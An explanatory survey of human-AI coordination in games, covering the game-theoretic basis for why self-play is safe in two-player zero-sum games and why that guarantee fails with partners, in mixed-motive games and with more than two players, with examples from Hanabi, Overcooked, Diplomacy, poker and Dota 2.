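# Human-AI coordination beyond two-player zero-sum games

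## Kinds of games and the test games used in this research

Human-AI coordination is the study of how AI agents can work well with people. Most of the research uses games, because a game has fixed rules and a score, and because some of AI's best-known successes came in games. Programs that learned by playing against copies of themselves became stronger than any person at chess, Go and two-player poker. In each of these games, whatever one player gains, the other loses. The same kind of training works much less well when the players have to help each other.

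A clear case comes from Hanabi, a card game in which the players build one joint score with a maximum of 25. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) tested one of the strongest Hanabi programs of the time, which averaged 23.99 points when it played with a copy of itself. They had 20 members of a board game club, who knew the game but were not experts, each play one game with the program, with no information about how it played. The average fell to 9.15, and 85% of the games ended early because the team had made three wrong plays. The same 20 people averaged 15.75 with a second program that had learned by a different method, so their inexperience can't explain the whole drop.

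Much of the trouble came from the hints that Hanabi players give each other. Two copies of a program that learn together can settle on any code for these hints. Hu and colleagues found two programs from separate training runs whose codes each worked well between copies of the same program. One hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but the other responded to the same hint by playing its second card.

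### Three kinds of game

A *player*, or *agent*, is anyone or anything that chooses actions in a game. Its *policy* is the rule that determines its action, or the probability of each action, given what it has seen. After each step the player receives a *reward*, which is a number, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward.

How good a policy is depends on the other players. Write $V_i(\pi)$ for the total reward that player $i$ can expect when everyone follows the policies $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N)$, and $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of everyone except $i$. In the definitions that Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, use, a *best response* is a policy that earns player $i$ the most against a given $\pi_{-i}$. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies that are all best responses to one another:

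$$V_i(\pi) \ge V_i(\pi'_i, \pi_{-i}) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every alternative } \pi'_i.$$

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. This definition doesn't determine whether the equilibrium is a good one, or which equilibrium the players will reach if there are several. How much that matters depends on the kind of game, which can be shown with tables for two players with two actions each. The first number in each cell is the reward of the player who chooses the row.

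In a *two-player zero-sum game*, whatever one player gains the other loses. In Matching Pennies, for example, both players show a coin, and the row player wins if the two sides match.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal odds. An equilibrium policy in such a game protects its user against any opponent. In other games, players who follow different equilibria can both end up with less than each could have secured alone, as Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) point out in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*.

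In a *common-payoff game* all players receive the same reward. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are in roughly this position.

| | Keep left | Keep right |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Keep right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

It is an equilibrium for both drivers to keep left or for both to keep right, and neither is better. Looking at one driver's policy alone can't show that keeping left is a mistake, because whether it works depends on what the other driver does. A shared habit that settles such a choice is called a *convention*.

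In a *mixed-motive game* the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting scores one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, uses the term *social dilemma* for situations where cooperation is better for everyone but each participant is tempted to gain at the others' expense. Baumann also distinguishes two motives for defecting, greed and fear. A remedy for one may not address the other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player may defect out of greed (to get 4 points instead of 3) or out of fear that the partner will defect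 (to get 1 point instead of 0). The Stag Hunt, where a hunter can join a risky joint hunt or settle for a safe hare, involves only fear. Chicken, where two drivers head straight at each other and the one who swerves loses face, involves only greed.

### The standard model of a common-payoff game

Most work on unfamiliar partners concerns common-payoff games in which each player sees only part of what is going on. The usual model is the *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP, which Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, set out for cases such as two robots that push a box together and can't afford to talk all the time. In a notation close to that of Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, it consists of

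$$(\mathcal{S},\; n,\; \{\mathcal{A}^i\},\; \{\mathcal{O}^i\},\; P,\; R,\; T,\; \gamma,\; \rho_0).$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible game states, $n$ is the number of players, $\mathcal{A}^i$ is the set of actions available to player $i$, and $\mathcal{O}^i$ is the function that determines what player $i$ sees of a state. $P$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and all players' actions. $R$ is the reward, $T$ is the number of steps, $\gamma$ is a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less, and $\rho_0$ gives the probability of each starting state.

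The game starts in a state drawn from $\rho_0$. At step $t$, each player $i$ receives an observation $o^i_t$ and adds it to $\tau^i_t$, its private history of observations and actions. Its policy $\pi^i(a^i_t \mid \tau^i_t)$ then gives the probability of each action. All players act at the same time, the state changes according to $P$, and every player receives the same reward $R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$, where $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the list of all their actions. This shared reward makes the game a common-payoff game. In Hanabi, the state includes every hand and the order of the deck, and a player's observation leaves out that player's own cards.

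Such problems are hard even for a single designer who writes all the policies. Bernstein and colleagues proved that with two or more agents the problem is complete for the class NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time). No algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, and an exact one will most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case. In their proof, each of two agents learns one position on a huge grid, but not the other's position, and has to name a tile to lay there. Rules restrict which tiles may lie next to each other, and if both agents get the same position they must name the same tile. The pair can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if both policies encode the same valid tiling of the entire grid, so two agents with different valid tilings will sometimes fail.

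This is also what goes wrong when two designers work apart, and a pair of scores makes it measurable. In *self-play* an agent trains by playing with copies of itself. The self-play score of a joint policy $\pi$ is what the copies can expect to earn together:

$$J_{\text{SP}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right].$$

*Cross-play* pairs agents that did not train together. Suppose one training run produces policies $\pi_A^1$ and $\pi_A^2$ for the two seats at the table, and another run produces $\pi_B^1$ and $\pi_B^2$. The cross-play score is the average over the two ways of mixing them:

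$$J_{\text{XP}}(\pi_A, \pi_B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[J_{\text{SP}}(\pi_A^1, \pi_B^2) + J_{\text{SP}}(\pi_B^1, \pi_A^2)\right].$$

*Inter-seed cross-play* pairs agents from two training runs that use the same method and differ only in their *seed*, the number that starts the random number generator. It takes little compute, and it is the main measure of *zero-shot coordination*, which means cooperating well from the first game with a partner never met in training.

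Chirra and colleagues call a high inter-seed score necessary but not sufficient for that, and the Hanabi program from the club experiment supports this. It scored a high 20.99 with programs that differed from it only in their seed, but only 9.15 with people. The inter-seed score also depends on how much the training runs differ. Hu and colleagues trained twelve programs by one self-play method, varying the neural network's design as well as the seed. These programs averaged 23.97 with their own copies and 2.52 with one another.

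### Hanabi, Overcooked and Diplomacy

Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, proposed Hanabi as a test for AI because its players have to work out what others mean. Two to five players hold cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and the team tries to lay out each colour in order. All players can see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn a player does one of three things:

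- give a hint, which points out all of one partner's cards of a chosen colour or a chosen number, and uses up one of the team's eight information tokens;
- discard a card, which recovers a token;
- play a card, which costs the team one of its three lives if the card doesn't fit.

The team scores one point for each card correctly laid, up to 25. Under the published rules, a team that loses all three lives scores zero, but many papers count the cards laid before the team lost. Hu and colleagues did this in the club experiment, so their 9.15 is higher than it would be under the published rules. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers score lost games the same way.

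Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game of Hanabi, too few to tell everyone the colour and number of every card that matters. Good players therefore use hints to convey more than their literal content. If a partner points out a single red card, the most likely reason is that the card can be played now, even though nobody has mentioned its number. Beginners draw such inferences in their first game. Hanabi therefore tests whether an agent can give and interpret signals that mean more than the rules specify.

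Overcooked is a more physical test. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version of the video game, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to the counter. Each delivery earns both players 20 points, and the score is the total over 400 steps. A cook can move in four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of them. Both players can see the whole kitchen, so each player's uncertainty is about what the partner will do next.

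The five original kitchens pose different problems. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily collide. In Coordination Ring, they must travel around a loop without blocking each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, one cook is closer to the onion pot and the other to the serving counter, and the team does best if each takes the job that suits their side. Forced Coordination separates the cooks so that neither can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across the middle counter is less obvious than carrying them around it but works better. A later version, Overcooked V2, adds kitchens where partners have to establish a convention while they play. Chirra and colleagues report the familiar gap for ordinary self-play in one kitchen, where agents earned 154 points with copies of themselves and minus 55 with agents trained from different random seeds.

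Diplomacy adds conflicting interests and more than two players. Seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe with 34 *supply centres*, and whoever controls 18 wins. Players write their orders in secret, and all orders take effect at once. A unit can hold, move, or support another unit, including another player's, and attacks often succeed only with support. Bakhtin and colleagues studied *no-press* Diplomacy, in which players can't send each other messages. In the full game, players negotiate before each turn and can break their promises.

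If the remaining players in Diplomacy agree to a draw, a common scoring rule gives player $i$ the share $C_i^2 / \sum_j C_j^2$, where $C_i$ is that player's number of centres. The shares always add up to one, so the seven-player game is zero-sum in the sense that the total is fixed, but it still leaves much room for cooperation. Suppose three players are left with 17, 10 and 7 centres, which gives them shares of about 0.66, 0.23 and 0.11. If the two weaker players work together and bring the position to 13, 12 and 9, the shares become about 0.43, 0.37 and 0.21, so both gain at the leader's expense. Diplomacy tests whether an agent can find such alliances and judge how long they will last.

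### How rare pure conflict is

Many researchers now pursue these questions under the name *Cooperative AI*, which goes back largely to the research agenda *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* by Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020). They define the field as AI research that helps individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. They name four things that cooperation needs: understanding other agents' beliefs, aims and abilities; communication; the ability to make commitments that others can rely on; and institutions such as norms or legal systems. They also warn that a group can use its skill at cooperating to exclude or coerce others.

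Part of their argument is that AI research had concentrated on purely conflicting games, where a gain for one player always goes with a loss for the other, and that such pure conflict hardly ever happens. In a game with two players and two actions each, each player can rank the four outcomes in 24 ways without ties, which gives 576 games if only the rankings matter. Marris, Gemp and colleagues (2024) note in *Visualizing 2×2 Normal-Form Games* that these reduce to 144 if games that differ only in how the actions are labelled count as one. Each ranking has exactly one reverse, so 24 of the 576 games are purely conflicting, or 6 of the 144. In another 6 of the 144, the two players' rankings are identical, and the remaining 132 are mixed.

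So about 96% of these games contain some common interest, though it can be very little. If games that differ only in who is the row player also count as one, 78 remain, and *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) divides them into 21 in which both players have the same favourite outcome and 57 in which they don't. The driving problem is also unusual in having two rival equilibria. *TMGBench* (2024), a test of strategic reasoning built on the 144 games, counts 18 with two equilibria in which the players don't randomise, 108 with one such equilibrium and 18 with none. Longer games such as Hanabi offer many more ways to coordinate than a table with four cells. A bigger weakness of the count is that it treats every ranking as equally likely, and nobody has shown that real situations are distributed that way. Dafoe and colleagues present the claim that pure conflict is rare in the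 real world as a belief, though a plausible one.

Their argument about a third player is that if A and C both gain whenever B loses, then A and C share an interest in B losing. Every pair among three players therefore cannot be strictly opposed unless the players are indifferent between many of the outcomes. This argument doesn't depend on counting tables. A game can avoid the shared interest by splitting into separate duels, but only if no player can interfere in a duel between the others. Usually players can interfere, as when they ally against the leader in Diplomacy.

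To show where research effort had gone, Dafoe and colleagues sorted papers on multi-agent problems by keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma", then looked at what different fields cited. Papers in machine learning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) gave around 10–15% of their multi-agent citations to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. The team says keywords are a rough guide, and even 15% is a minority, but the difference between fields is still large. It is understandable, because two-player zero-sum games are easier to solve and come with guarantees.

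The emphasis has since moved to mixed motives. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*, a unit of an online course on cooperative AI, describes the field as primarily concerned with them. The reasons it gives are that most dealings between people involve mixed motives, in families and workplaces as much as in markets, and that companies already have commercial reasons to make AI agents work well where everyone shares a goal.

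Dafoe and colleagues also distinguish between *vertical* and *horizontal* coordination. Coordination is vertical when one party has the right to direct the other, as when a person gives tasks to an email assistant. If the assistant wants what the person wants, the two are in a common-payoff game and only need to understand each other and divide the work. Coordination is horizontal when several parties have separate interests that all count. One of the agenda's examples is a driver who blocks the cars behind while waiting for a parking space. The driver would let them pass, but only if none of them will take the space. Even if each car were driven by a computer that served its owner perfectly, they would all be stuck until one could make a promise that the others had reason to believe.

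## Why self-play is safe in two-player zero-sum games, and where the guarantee ends

The self-play programs that beat people at chess, Go and two-player poker never met a person in training. Their human opponents were as unfamiliar to them as the board game club was to the Hanabi program, yet they kept winning. The usual explanation is a mathematical guarantee for two-player zero-sum games, which rests on three claims:

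1. Self-play of a suitable kind converges to an equilibrium.
2. Every equilibrium policy is a *maximin policy*, which means that its reward against the worst possible opponent is as high as any policy can make it. That reward is the *value* of the game.
3. Players can mix and match equilibria. If each player takes a policy from a different equilibrium, the two policies still form an equilibrium.

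An AI that has found an equilibrium through self-play will therefore not lose on average against any opponent, as long as the rules favour neither side or the players alternate sides (Brown and Sandholm, 2019).

### How self-play reaches an equilibrium

Plain self-play, in which an agent always faces its latest version, can cycle through the same strategies. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, an agent that mostly plays rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that such agents may forget how to beat their own earlier versions. One remedy is *fictitious self-play*, where the agent trains against a mixture of all its past policies. This wastes many games on weak opponents, so some designers pick past versions that are still hard to beat.

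Other algorithms work with *regret*, which is the difference between what the best single policy would have earned against the opponent's actual moves and what the player did earn. An algorithm is *no-regret* if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Suppose two such learners play many rounds of a two-player zero-sum game. Write $V(x, y)$ for the row player's expected reward when the row player follows policy $x$ and the column player follows $y$, so that the column player's reward is $-V(x, y)$. Let $w$ be the row player's average reward over all rounds, and let $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ be the averages of the policies that the two players used. Once both have an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$,

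$$V(x, \bar{y}) \le w + \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad V(\bar{x}, y) \ge w - \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } y.$$

The left inequality restates the row player's regret, and the right one restates the column player's. Together they mean that neither player can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by departing from the pair $(\bar{x}, \bar{y})$, so the pair approaches an equilibrium as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The proof covers only the average policies, and the latest policies may still cycle.

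*Counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR) applies this idea to every decision in a long game. After each practice hand of poker, the algorithm calculates how much better or worse each alternative action would have done, adds this to a running total, and makes the actions with the highest totals more likely. Brown and Sandholm write that, for at least the six years before their paper, every competitive Texas hold'em program had used some form of CFR.

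### Why an equilibrium policy is safe against anyone

Let $(x^*, y^*)$ be an equilibrium and let $v = V(x^*, y^*)$. The row player can't raise $V$ by changing policy alone, and the column player can't lower it. In symbols,

$$V(x, y^*) \le v \le V(x^*, y) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } y.$$

By the right half, $x^*$ earns at least $v$ against every opponent. By the left half, no policy earns more than $v$ against $y^*$, so no policy can secure more than $v$. This makes $x^*$ a maximin policy, and the same argument for the other player gives

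$$\max_x \min_y V(x, y) = v = \min_y \max_x V(x, y).$$

This equality is the *minimax theorem*, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. Its two sides depend only on the game, so every equilibrium has the same value $v$.

It follows that strategies from different equilibria can be combined. Suppose $(x', y')$ is another equilibrium and the row player plays $x^*$ against $y'$. The row player gets at least $v$, because $x^*$ guarantees that much, and at most $v$, because $y'$ limits every opponent to that much. The payoff is therefore exactly $v$, and for the same two reasons neither player can improve on it alone, so $(x^*, y')$ is also an equilibrium.

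A lopsided version of Matching Pennies illustrates both results. Either player may pass instead of showing a coin, and the column player may also fold. The table shows how much the column player pays the row player.

| | Heads | Tails | Pass | Fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 10 | −5 | 1 | 3 |
| **Tails** | −5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| **Pass** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

If the row player shows heads with probability $p$ and tails otherwise, the average payment is $10p - 5(1-p)$ against heads and $-5p + 5(1-p)$ against tails. Both equal 1 when $p = 0.4$. This mix also earns 1 against a pass and 3 against a fold, so it guarantees an average of at least 1 against any opponent, as does always passing. The column player also has two good policies, since showing heads 40% of the time and always passing both limit the row player's average to at most 1.

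One training run might learn to mix and another to pass. If the player that mixes faces the player that passes, the row player still averages 1, and neither can gain by changing strategy. An opponent who sometimes folds by mistake only loses more.

The guarantee protects against losing on average, but it doesn't promise the largest possible win. For example, a player who chooses at random in Rock-Paper-Scissors breaks even on average, whatever the opponent does. In larger games people make mistakes, and *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason equilibrium programs often beat people in practice. A program could try to win more by exploiting an opponent's habits, but it would usually give up its protection, because the opponent could change those habits at any moment.

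### Why a shared reward turns the guarantee around

The proof uses opposed interests at one point. If the column player can't gain by changing policy, then no such change can hurt the row player, because one player's gain is the other's loss. With a shared reward this reasoning fails. Suppose $(x^*, y^*)$ is the best that two partners can achieve together. Then

$$V(x^*, y) \le V(x^*, y^*) \quad \text{for all } y,$$

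so whatever the partner does instead, the reward stays the same or falls.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small game trees. In each, the AI first goes left or right, and then a person goes left or right. In the competitive tree, the person wants to keep the AI's reward low. The AI goes right, where it will get 3 if the person replies well, but the person replies badly and the AI gets 7. In the cooperative tree, both want a high reward. The AI goes left, where the right reply gives both of them 8, but the person goes left by mistake and they get 1, the worst outcome in the tree.

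In both trees the AI plans as if the other player will play perfectly. This is cautious against an opponent, whose mistakes can only help the AI, but optimistic with a partner, whose mistakes can lower the payoff they share. The trees don't show how often people make such mistakes or how much the mistakes lower the payoff, so Carroll and colleagues went on to test self-play agents with people in Overcooked.

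Cooperation can also fail when nobody makes a mistake. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, use a game with the same payoff table as the example of two drivers on a narrow road. A driver who learned to keep left and one who learned to keep right get 0 when they meet, because their policies come from different equilibria.

The drivers could still look for a policy that is safe against anyone. The maximin policy is to toss a coin, which earns 0.5 on average whatever the other driver does. Two drivers with the same convention earn twice that, so playing for the worst case is a poor way to cooperate.

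Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that even with infinite compute and memory, self-play couldn't ensure good play with people, because a complex game may have any number of workable conventions and people use only a few of them. For example, agents trained without human data that could send each other free-form messages would almost certainly not end up speaking English. The number of players also matters. The self-play program DORA was superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy, but did badly in the seven-player game with anyone except copies of itself.

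### Why a third player breaks the guarantee

The guarantee can fail in a zero-sum game with three players. Brown and Sandholm's example is the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. In equilibrium the players are evenly spaced, but there are infinitely many such arrangements. If each player works out a different one, the points they choose will probably not be evenly spaced.

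Ge and colleagues use an even simpler game, in which three players each choose 0 or 1. If all three choose the same number, everyone gets 0 points. Otherwise the two in the majority get ½ each and the third player gets −1. Everyone choosing 0 is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing 1, so a player who learned one equilibrium loses a point to two players who learned the other.

Ge and colleagues tested self-play against two fixed opponents who chose 1 with 51% probability. The best response is to always choose 1. Depending on the version of self-play, between 42% and 52% of training runs instead settled on always choosing 0, which lost about 0.01 points per game, even though some versions started from an exact copy of the opponents' policy. A no-regret algorithm that trained directly against the opponents learned the best response in every run and gained about 0.01 points per game.

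The loss was much larger in a 30-player game, where the best choice depends on how many players pick option A. Every version of self-play moved to an equilibrium that was wrong for the actual opponents and lost 12.67 points per game, while training against those opponents earned 1 point. Ge and colleagues designed these games to expose the failure, so the results show that it can happen but not how common it is.

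They also prove, more generally, that in some symmetric zero-sum games with more than two players, every fixed policy can lose, even if all the opponents have to use the same policy as one another. An AI in such a game therefore can't rely on a fixed policy and has to learn something about its opponents.

### Coarse correlated equilibria and the loss of correlation

With more than two players, or with interests that aren't opposed, self-play may not reach a Nash equilibrium at all. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026), which treats the alignment of language models as a game, notes that no general theory shows no-regret self-play converging to a Nash equilibrium once there are more than two players. What no-regret learners do reach is a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. This is a probability distribution $\mu$ over the combined actions of all players such that no player would gain by committing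 in advance to one fixed action:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu}[V_i(a)] \ge \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu}[V_i(a'_i, a_{-i})] \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every action } a'_i.$$

A traffic light produces such a distribution. Half the time one road has green and the other red, and half the time the colors are swapped. The drivers' actions are correlated because both see the same light. For agents in training, a shared history of earlier rounds can correlate their actions in the same way.

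A stranger doesn't share that history. To use a policy outside training, a designer has to extract the *marginal policy*, which keeps the probability of each of the player's own actions but drops their correlation with the other players' actions. MacQueen and Wright show how much this can hurt a player in a two-player game.

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1, 0 | −1, −1 |
| **b** | −1, −1 | 0, 1 |

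Suppose the players choose (a, a) half of the time and (b, b) the other half. Each earns 0.5 on average. If the row player committed to a, it would earn 0, and if it committed to b, it would earn −0.5. The same is true of the column player by symmetry, so neither gains by committing to one action, and this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Each player's marginal policy is to choose a or b with equal odds. If the players follow these policies independently, all four cells are equally likely and each player averages −0.25. The row player would do better by always choosing a, so the two marginal policies don't form an equilibrium.

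This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where the proof from regret shows that the average policies are themselves close to an equilibrium.

### Measuring how much a stranger can cost

MacQueen and Wright call the possible loss the *vulnerability* of a set of policies. Let $\pi$ be the policies from training and $S$ the set of policies that the new players might use. For player $i$,

$$\operatorname{Vul}_i(\pi, S) = V_i(\pi) - \min_{\pi'_{-i} \in S} V_i(\pi_i, \pi'_{-i}).$$

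The vulnerability is the reward in training minus the reward with the worst new players in $S$, assuming these players can't correlate their actions. It is at most 0 for an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game and 1 for a driver who has learned to keep left.

The most instructive example is Offense-Defense, a game with three players. Player 0 either relaxes or defends. Players 1 and 2 each choose whether to attack player 0 or the other attacker. An attack on player 0 takes $\beta$ points from player 0 if they relax and nothing if they defend. If player 1 attacks player 2 while player 2 attacks player 0, player 1 takes $\beta$ points from player 2, and vice versa. If players 1 and 2 attack each other, the attacks cancel out. The table gives the rewards of players 0, 1 and 2, in that order, when player 0 relaxes.

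| | Player 2 attacks 1 | Player 2 attacks 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 attacks 2** | 0, 0, 0 | −β, β, 0 |
| **Player 1 attacks 0** | −β, 0, β | −2β, β, β |

Suppose that in training, players 1 and 2 attack each other and player 0 relaxes. Everyone gets 0, and this is an equilibrium. If player 1 alone switches to attacking player 0, player 1 gains $\beta$ from that attack but loses $\beta$ to player 2. The same holds for player 2. Player 0 would also get 0 by defending, so it has no reason to change.

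If player 0 uses this policy against two strangers who both attack player 0, it loses $2\beta$ and they gain $\beta$ each, so the vulnerability is $2\beta$. Always defending would have secured 0, but nothing in training favoured defending over relaxing. An equilibrium only ensures that no opponent gains by changing alone. That is enough in a two-player zero-sum game, because a change that doesn't help the opponent can't hurt the player. In Offense-Defense, player 0 loses $\beta$ if one opponent switches to attacking it, even though that opponent gains nothing overall, and if both opponents switch together, they both gain.

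### Games that are close to a sum of duels

Offense-Defense consists of two-player zero-sum games, one for each pair of players, and each player's reward is the sum of their results in those games. This makes it a *constant-sum polymatrix game*, in which each player chooses one action to use against every other player, and each pair's rewards add up to a constant.

In such games, the marginal policies of a coarse correlated equilibrium always form a Nash equilibrium, so losing the correlation does no harm. But the equilibrium may still be unsafe, as Offense-Defense shows. MacQueen and Wright therefore add a second condition, *subgame stability*: policies that are in equilibrium in the whole game must also be nearly in equilibrium in each separate duel. The policies in Offense-Defense fail this condition because player 1 would gain $\beta$ by attacking in the duel with player 0.

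Their theorem covers any game with $n$ players whose rewards differ by at most $\delta$ from those of some constant-sum polymatrix game. Suppose also that whenever no player of the polymatrix game can gain more than $2n\delta$ by changing alone, no player can gain more than $\gamma$ by changing alone in any single duel. Then the marginal policies that come out of no-regret self-play satisfy

$$\operatorname{Vul}_i \le (n-1)\gamma + 2\delta$$

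against any opponents at all. The proof takes the duels one by one. Because the player's reward is a sum, the opponents can do their worst separately. Each duel is a two-player constant-sum game in which the policies are within $\gamma$ of an equilibrium, so each opponent can cost the player at most $\gamma$, and there are at most $n-1$ opponents. The $2\delta$ comes from replacing the real rewards with those of the polymatrix game and back again.

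In Offense-Defense with $n = 3$, $\gamma = \beta$ and $\delta = 0$, so the bound is $2\beta$, which is exactly player 0's loss. In a two-player zero-sum game, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are both 0, so the bound reduces to the original guarantee.

A real game may be close to a sum of two-player games only when people play it sensibly. MacQueen and Wright therefore proved a second version of the theorem that covers only policies that self-play can learn. They tested it on three-player Leduc poker, a small game with eight cards, two rounds of betting, one private card per player and one public card. They trained 900 sets of policies with a faster form of CFR, divided them into 30 groups of 30, and looked for the polymatrix game that best fitted each group.

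On average $\delta$ was 0.009 and $\gamma$ was 0.004, which puts the bound at about 0.026. The bounds were on average 2.5 times as high as the vulnerability measured by having policies from different runs play one another, so the theorem gives a realistic estimate in this game. In a tiny three-player version of Hanabi, by contrast, $\delta$ was 0.5 and the bound was 1, the full reward of the game. The measured vulnerability was also about 1, because different runs had learned different signals.

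The Leduc result is limited because the strangers were policies from the same algorithm, not people or players trying to do harm. They were also fairly similar to one another. On a scale from 0 (the same) to 1 (completely different), the largest difference within a group averaged about 0.22. The group with the most varied policies also had the highest vulnerability, so more diverse opponents might have caused larger losses.

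### Six-player poker

No theory explained the success of Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm's program for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, and MacQueen and Wright wanted to explain it. Pluribus computed its basic strategy from self-play alone, using a form of CFR, in eight days on one 64-core server, for about $144 in rented computing time. During play, it searches for improvements to that strategy in the situations that come up.

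Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus against professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker. In the first experiment, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands with five professionals at the table. It won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. In the second, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won an average of 32 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 15. Both results were statistically significant, but the first only narrowly, so the size of that advantage is uncertain.

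Pluribus's success did not depend on having an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm say that their methods are not guaranteed to find one with six players, and that it isn't clear that playing one would be wise anyway. They aimed instead to beat strong human players. MacQueen and Wright conjecture that this worked because good players stay in a part of the game that is close to a stable sum of two-player zero-sum games. The full game is too large for them to check this, and their best evidence comes from Leduc poker.

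Poker also requires very little cooperation. Bakhtin and colleagues call six-player poker highly adversarial. The copies of Pluribus couldn't deliberately team up against the professional because they didn't know who their opponents were. Pluribus's success is therefore weak evidence about games like Diplomacy, where players have to find allies.

### Dota 2 and the question of teamwork

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. It has ten players, but researchers usually count it as a two-player zero-sum game. Brown and Sandholm do so because players on one team share a goal and can communicate without limit. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a program that nearly meets these conditions. Five copies of one neural network control the five heroes and receive nearly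 the same information, so the team is in effect one player.

OpenAI Five trained by self-play, with 80% of games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. In April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, including 3,140 that opponents abandoned, and lost the remaining 42 games to 29 different teams. Brown and Sandholm observe that people learned to beat the Dota 2 and StarCraft II programs with experience. They suggest that the training methods, which have no proof of convergence, had not reached an equilibrium. So even in a game where an unbeatable policy exists, a strong program may not have learned it.

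People could also join OpenAI Five as teammates, though opinions differ about what its success shows. OpenAI (2019) reported that the program could do this despite having trained only with copies of itself. Its developers had assumed that playing with people would take dedicated training and were very surprised by how well it worked. Testers said they felt supported and had fun, and one recalled a computer-controlled hero giving its life for hers. OpenAI saw how easily the program could play with people as a hopeful sign that future AI systems can be very beneficial to them.

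Carroll and colleagues are more sceptical, suggesting that mixed teams may have done well because the AI players were so good individually, not because they coordinated with the people. *Towards Controllable Agent in MOBA Games with Generative Modeling* (2021), a paper about games of this type, attributes the advantage mainly to individual ability and adds that the agents treat human partners as perfect players or as similar to themselves, which may weaken cooperation. The training of OpenAI Five fits either view. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025), a setting called Team Spirit controlled how far the heroes shared their rewards. It started low so that each hero learned to fight well, and rose later to favour team success.

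OpenAI's evidence is inconclusive. In its exhibition match, both teams combined people with AI players, so a mixed team was bound to win. Testers' impressions also can't distinguish a helpful partner from a strong one. A better test would compare two AI teammates of equal individual skill, only one of which had learned to work with people. Another would use tasks that nobody can do alone, like the Forced Coordination kitchen in Overcooked. Later researchers still treated the problem as unsolved. *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games* (2023) gives agents in Honor of Kings, a similar game, explicit commands for communicating with human teammates, on the grounds that earlier systems had focused on competing with people.

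### Which settings inherit the guarantee

The guarantee holds fully in two-player zero-sum games, to the extent that training has reached an equilibrium. It also protects a team against its opponents in a zero-sum game between two teams, if one program controls the whole team and all its members share what they know. It no longer holds when a person takes over one of the team's characters, because the teammates are then playing a common-payoff game with each other. A weaker guarantee holds in games with more players if they are close to a stable sum of two-player zero-sum games, as three-player Leduc poker seems to be and larger poker games may be.

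The guarantee doesn't extend to common-payoff games with unfamiliar partners, to mixed-motive games in general, or to zero-sum games in which opponents can gain by acting together.

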